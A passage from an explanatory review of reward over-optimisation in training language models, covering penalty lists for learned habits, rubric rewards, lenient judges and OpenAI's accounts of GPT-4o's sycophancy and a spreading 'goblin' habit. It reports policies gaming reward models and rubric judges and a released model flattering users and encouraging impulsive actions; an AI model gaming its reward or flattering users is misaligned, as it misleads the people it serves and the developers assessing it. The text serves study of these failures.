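Suppose report A from the first section, which scored 2.0, triggers two penalties and the other three trigger none. The scores become 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5, with a mean of 0.25. A's advantage drops from 1.5 to 0.75, the same as B's. If all four reports had triggered the same two penalties, every score would have fallen by one point and the advantages would not have changed. A penalty can only work while some texts in a group avoid the habit, so it has to be introduced before the habit becomes universal.

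For counselling, the system wrote 20 penalties over 200 steps. They covered asking several questions at once, opening with filler such as "Okay, so", offering the patient a list of options, and using dashes between nearly every clause. The 15 penalties for stories covered garbled text, repeated epilogues, stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, and opponents who change their minds after one short speech.

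| Task and reward | Best result | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies trained with penalties scored lower with the reward model but better on both benchmarks than those trained without them. They also did better at the end of training than the other policies did at their peak, so the penalties helped more than stopping early would have. Their results on both benchmarks still fell slightly from their best.

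The policy trained on the reward model alone triggered at least one of the 20 penalties in over 90% of its replies to new conversations, with an average of more than four per reply. When training included the penalties, the average was below two. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew similarly in both runs until a penalty covered it. Several common habits persisted at a low rate until the end of training, and their penalties stayed on the list.

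The main doubt is that the policy may have learned to avoid what GLM 5.2 scores low, since GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the results. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations. The advantage of training with penalties was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2, so the result does not depend on one judge, at least in counselling. But no people compared the texts, and the ratings Li and colleagues collected show that a language model's ratings can be far from a reader's.

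The method also finds common habits faster than rare ones. If a habit appears in 5% of texts, a random sample like the one GLM 5.2 reads has about a 47% chance of containing it in responses to two different requests, so the system would need about two rounds to meet that condition. At 1%, the chance is about 4%, and the system would need about 25 rounds on average, or 125 training steps. False claims are harder to find because an invented bus range and an invented charging cost have no wording in common, and the model that writes the penalties does not look anything up.

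### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues tested two other remedies in counselling. The first was to train on longer conversations. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of their scores. Because the reward model's input included the earlier replies, it could penalise a reply that again began with "Okay". Much as before, the reward rose throughout, while the MindEval result improved and then fell. Several of the same habits returned, including stacked questions and menus of options.

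The second remedy was to correct the reward model. The researchers made about 15,000 new pairs from texts accumulated during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, and the rejected reply to the same conversation triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 examples.

The new model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. A policy trained on the new model alone still peaked on MindEval and then declined as its reward rose. The penalties the system wrote against the new model were mostly different. They included penalties for labelling the patient's remarks as "really useful" and for ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night."

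The one-word endings may be a side effect of the correction. Many of the original penalties are for extra words, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter, and the new reward model could have learned to reward brevity in general. Stacked questions also returned, although the new pairs had targeted them.

In this test, language models labelled the new pairs, and the preferred replies had to score well with the original reward model, so any bias that the penalties missed would have carried over into them. Pairs labelled by psychologists might have worked better. The researchers conclude that a policy is likely to find other weaknesses even after developers correct the known ones. One round of correction in one task is modest evidence for such a general claim, but the claim agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that some over-optimisation remains after four rounds of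 retraining.

Test accuracy can miss differences between reward models that affect what policies learn. Policies trained on two reward models developed different habits, even though the models' accuracy on a test set differed by only 0.13 points. The test pairs were collected before the policies were trained, when few replies had these habits, so the test could not measure how either model would score a policy that used them constantly.

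### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Labels behind the reward model | Other limits on the text | Judges of the results | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongWriter-Zero* | Manually labelled pairs | Rewards for length, format and little repetition | Language models, then three people | Stock openings, impressive terms, reworded repetition |
| Li and colleagues, general reward model | 80,000 pairs, labellers not stated | A cap of 1,024 tokens | GPT-4, then four of the authors | Very long answers |
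| Baldo and colleagues, counselling | Preferences derived from psychologists' annotations | None in the first run | Three language models | "Okay", stacked questions, menus of options |
| Baldo and colleagues, stories | Reddit votes | None in the first run | One language model | "Galactic" |

The length reward probably explains why LongWriter-Zero did not drift towards ever longer texts, as the policy in the study by Li and colleagues did. This is an inference, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. LongWriter-Zero used a reward model with 72 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues used one with 3 billion, and Gao and colleagues found larger reward models harder to exploit. LongWriter-Zero reports tests without planning and without extra pretraining, but none that removed any of the three rewards.

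A tendency to write at length does less harm when people ask for long texts. People liked LongWriter-Zero's texts after asking for long ones, but disliked the long answers in the other study, where they had mostly asked short questions.

Policies in all three experiments developed habitual openings ("Early morning", "Certainly!" and "Okay"). The way GRPO works may explain this. Every text needs an opening, so if one opening scores slightly higher, updates from thousands of different requests all push the policy towards it. A particular fact, such as the range of an electric bus, matters in only a few requests. The policy can therefore get far more training on a small bias towards one opening than on a large preference for correct facts.

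None of the experiments checked claims against outside evidence, either in the reward or in the main evaluation. They document changes in style and length well, but they probably would not have detected an increase in invented facts like the one Wang and colleagues found when they asked their policies about things that do not exist.

### Flattery in a released model

OpenAI has published accounts of two habits in released models that it linked to rewards. Neither account blames pairwise judgements.

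On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The report does not describe the primary reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs data probably contributed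 but has not been shown to be the sole cause.

A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own request, usually without seeing an alternative. An annotator making a pairwise judgement compares two answers, so a flattering answer may be judged against a franker one. People may still prefer the flattering answer when they see both.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. In this kind of test, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, which is the same sort of feedback that had helped to train it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response,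 a decision it later called wrong.

### A taste for goblins

The second habit was harmless and easier to trace. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the cause was a reward for a playful style called Nerdy, one of several personalities users could choose.

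Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't, and found that the Nerdy reward tended to favour those that did in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. OpenAI does not say whether the reward was a model trained on human comparisons, a language model with instructions, or something else. The case therefore shows how a reward can spread a habit, but it does not show that pairwise judgements caused this one.

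Mentions of the creatures also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded them. During training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. Similarly, Baldo and colleagues' policy carried habits from its scored answers into its unscored reasoning.

Developers can entrench a model's habit by training on its outputs. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, in the texts that GPT-5.5 was trained to imitate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before the company found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the goblins.

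OpenAI warns that such outputs can also end up in preference data. Annotators' choices could then fail to correct a habit that the outputs share. If both bus reports in every pair open with the same phrase, annotators cannot choose a report without it, and a reward model trained on their choices will not learn that they are tired of it.

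## Adding written criteria and reasoning judges

A judge using a rubric can penalise an omission that both texts in a pair share, because it checks each text against written criteria instead of against the other text. Developers use rubrics in place of learned preferences or alongside them.

### How a rubric reward works

For each request, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. An LLM judge then reads the policy's text and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the text earns:

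R = (sum of wₖ sₖ) / (sum of wₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the council's bus report might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends for or against replacing the 40 buses | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Gives the cost of charging equipment at the depot | 3 | Not met | 0 |
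| States the range of an electric bus | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Compares yearly running costs | 1 | Met | 1 |

The report earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7, and a developer can see why it lost the other 0.3. But the reward would be the same if the report gave a false range, because the third criterion only requires it to state one. A stricter criterion could require the 250 km measured in the test, but whoever writes the rubric would have to know that figure.

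Rubrics can also give points for avoiding listed faults. As with Dynalize's penalties, a criterion affects the GRPO update only if some texts in the group meet it and others don't.

### Written and learned criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, presents rubrics as a middle ground between checkable answers and preference rankings. It argues that rubrics divide quality into parts people can understand, while rankings often bring "human artifacts" and extra operational work. Scale AI reports that its best rubric-trained policy scored 0.319 on a set of HealthBench medical questions, compared with 0.249 for a policy trained on simple overall ratings. HealthBench also grades answers with physician-written rubrics, so the test resembles the training reward. The comparison also doesn't show that rubrics beat a reward model trained on pairwise judgements.

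Supporters of learned preferences, including Baldo and colleagues, reply that some qualities are hard to list. In *Ending AI Slop*, Castello Branco (2026) advises developers to verify the constraints they can specify and "preserve the preferences you cannot average". She founded Taste Labs, a company that works on subjective qualities such as design and writing, so she has a commercial interest in this view.

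The two sides mostly have different qualities in mind. Rubrics suit content that a developer can list, such as charging costs, while learned preferences suit qualities such as ease of reading.

Developers can also revise the reward during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a policy against a reward from a prompted language model and stop when over-optimisation begins. They then collect written feedback from experts on a small number of outputs and use it to update the reward.

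### Rewards for research reports

The research-report system *O-Researcher* combines an LLM judge's grades with two automatic checks:

R = 0.6 × quality + 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format

The quality part is the average of the judge's four grades. The format part checks only that the output has correctly closed tags and a marked final answer. The tool-use part depends on the policy's number of searches or page visits, whichever is lower. It is 0 when that number is two or less, rises steadily to 1 at eight, and drops to −1 above eight.

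These numbers create odd incentives. If the quality score runs from 0 to 1, going from eight searches and page visits to nine lowers the reward by 0.4 points, as much as a drop of two-thirds of the quality scale. Going from two to eight adds 0.2 points even if the policy uses nothing it finds. The prompt requires a citation after every key fact, but no part of the reward specifically measures whether the cited page supports the fact. A bus report could cite a range test, misstate its result and still receive a high reward.

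During training, the average length rose steadily and the policy opened more pages. The researchers suggest that the policy learned to write more detailed reports, though a judge that grades comprehensiveness may also have rewarded length itself.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o mini, which is weak at this task, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

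A panel of three frontier models from different developers then checked the judge's marks. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked the policy as meeting. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
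| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit from the weak judge was eventually undeserved. It gave credit for criteria that were only partly met, for claims the text never stated, and for text that was only on the right general topic. For example, it might accept a paragraph about charging as a statement of what charging equipment costs. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

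Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without a panel, when progress stops. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. It tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the stopping point it indicated was within 100 steps of the peak in those scores.

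A better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of requests when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

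The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a bus report should contain than every way it could mislead a council. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 28% to 43%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%.

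Only a panel of LLMs judged these answers. The panel had to grade conciseness, which may have led it to take length into account. But Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists a bias towards longer answers among the known weaknesses of LLM judges. That bias would have favoured the trained policy, whose answers had become much longer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this kind of hacking by planting known biases in a judge. Because they knew which biases the policy could exploit, they could identify when it began exploiting them.

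### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric by repeating an easy way of satisfying one criterion. If a criterion asks for a well-organised answer, for example, the policy may open every text with a neat bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step to try to prevent this. The same criteria remain for every text in a group, so the texts' scores stay comparable. The report above would score 7 out of 7 if the bus rubric lost its charging criterion for one step, and 5 out of 8 if it lost the range criterion instead.

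The training judge was GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded the policy on questions from separate benchmarks. For an eight-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions without dropout, the benchmark score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
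|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Claude assigned all the scores in the table. Dropout raised the late scores in 11 of 12 comparisons across three model sizes, by up to three points in medicine and seven in science. Scores still fell, but more slowly. In science, the largest policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

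Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both cover charging costs, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that drops similar criteria together, and it improved Claude's scores further.

Dropout cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubrics. Claude also graded with rubrics, so this experiment would probably not have detected a decline like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing faults in the rubrics before training.

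### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

Rubrics can also favour the wrong text before any training. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed one section from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then judged the results, preferring the AI-written section to the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 wrote for each paper, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

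The rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so an introduction that summarised the whole paper could outscore the author's own, which deliberately left out details. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same preference for inclusion in medical and science rubrics.

To correct it, the Meta researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions that another model follows when it writes rubrics. In each round, the revising model was given the score gap between the human and AI sections, along with the worst failures, and changed the instructions to shift the gap in favor of the human sections. On held-out papers, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind the AI ones to 2.76 points ahead. The new rubrics rewarded including only what belongs in the section.

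Such a method could produce rubrics that just recognise human writing, so the researchers told the revising model to avoid superficial signs and compared the rubrics' scores on papers of different quality. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in well-written papers but by only 0.37 in poorly written ones, which suggests that the rubrics measure some real quality.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics. After the first round, they wrote new rubrics aimed at the policy's remaining faults and trained it again. They used a third set of rubrics only for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human sections score 10.

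| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the score only on the rubrics used in training and sharply lowered it on the second set. The gain on the third set after two rounds is better evidence of improvement, because the policy never trained on those rubrics. Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained policy (9.6) just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (9.4). But Claude's lowest score comes from rubrics that the policy trained on, and the two are level on the third set.

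The method worked well for continuing stories, raising the score from 2.8 to 8.2. It helped much less with Wikipedia sections, where the score rose from 2.7 to 4.0 while GPT-5.6 reached 8.9. The researchers suspect the training judge was too weak for that task.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work in September, claiming they had "solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence is 38 blind judgements by the researchers themselves, who preferred the trained policy to the original Qwen model 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. Those margins are too large to be chance. But nobody compared the policy's texts with the expert originals, a leading model's texts, or those of a policy trained on ordinary rubrics.

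Training also changed the prose in ways the rubric scores did not reflect. In stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The researchers then used a program to score how closely features such as sentence length matched the human author's, and multiplied the reward by that score. This brought the average down to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

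### Judges that write their own criteria

Some generative reward models write criteria for each request and then use them to compare two texts. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Alibaba for Chinese creative writing. The model writes principles for the pair, then a critique, and then scores each text from 0 to 10. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 pairs from the company's own preference data.

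Jia and colleagues pick one text at random from a group of 16 and compare the others with it, which takes 15 critiques instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. A text that beats the chosen one gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. They discard groups in which nearly all the texts win or nearly all lose, because the policy learns little from them.

They compared this method with GRPO on a scalar reward model, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

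| Measure | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative-writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Policy's score on the company's test (1.23 before training) | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench (6.89 before training) | 8.87 | 8.29 |

The policy trained with the less accurate reward model did better on the company's test, which was scored by another reward model fitted to human annotations. The policy trained with the scalar reward model had begun to write unreadable text but scored higher on WritingBench, so that benchmark can give high scores to badly over-optimised writing. The other policy's texts were about a third shorter and contained a seventh as much material explaining how well they met the request. The policies differed in training algorithm as well as reward model, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible for these results.

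The human evidence for the generative model is weaker. The researchers trained two more policies, both starting from a model that had already learned to write by imitation, and had people compare the policies' texts on 166 requests. The policy trained with the generative model won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Training the generative model also took a lot of compute. It can learn only from pairs where some of its sampled verdicts are right and others wrong. Late in training, more than 95% of the prompts did not meet this condition, and the researchers had to stop before accuracy levelled off.

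*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design at Baidu. A language model writes roughly five criteria for each request, and a generative reward model trained on LitBench's story votes and a set of short greetings picks the better of two texts. The reward model reached 80.7% accuracy on LitBench, slightly above the 78% of Fein and colleagues' best models. Training raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's WritingBench score from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. An AI critic gave those scores, and Jia and colleagues' results are a reason to treat them with caution.

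A text earns a writing reward of +2 if it beats another from its group and −2 if it loses. Wins and losses within a group roughly cancel, so the average writing reward stays near zero however good the texts become. The rise in overall reward that Wei and colleagues report therefore probably comes mostly from the other parts, which penalise the wrong length and wrong use of a plan.

### What a combined reward can cover

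A developer could combine a rubric for omissions, a preference model for readability, and a program that checks length. For the bus report, the rubric would catch missing charging costs, the preference model would catch clumsy prose, and the program would catch a length of 5,000 words. None of them would reliably catch a wrong figure for the bus's range. Annotators often miss such errors, a rubric may only require that a figure be given, and an LLM judge without search may accept a wrong one. Adding more judges does not help if they accept the same wrong figure, but a reward that checks claims can help.

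LLM judges can also disagree with people about whether a text meets a criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. When the experts said a text failed a criterion, LLM judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but they also rejected many texts that the experts accepted, and such strictness can leave good work unrewarded. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was instead too lenient, which a policy can exploit.

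Even when each part works, one can dominate the others. Reports A and C from the first section had preference scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Suppose A omits the charging costs and gets 0.7 from the rubric, while C includes them and gets 1.0. If a developer adds the two scores, A wins by 2.7 to 1.5. For C to win, the rubric would need more than five times the weight of the preference score, because rubric scores vary so much less.

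Dividing each part by its standard deviation within the group puts the parts on the same scale, but it also inflates small differences, as in the original GRPO. If C scores higher on the rubric than three tied reports, its rubric advantage is about 1.7 whether the gap is 0.3 or 0.01.

Fixed penalties can also outweigh a judgement of quality. Wei and colleagues subtract five points from a long text if the policy wrote it without a plan. A text that wins its comparison but has no plan gets −3, while one that loses but has a plan gets −2, so training favours the worse text. The better text would score higher only if the penalty were below four points.
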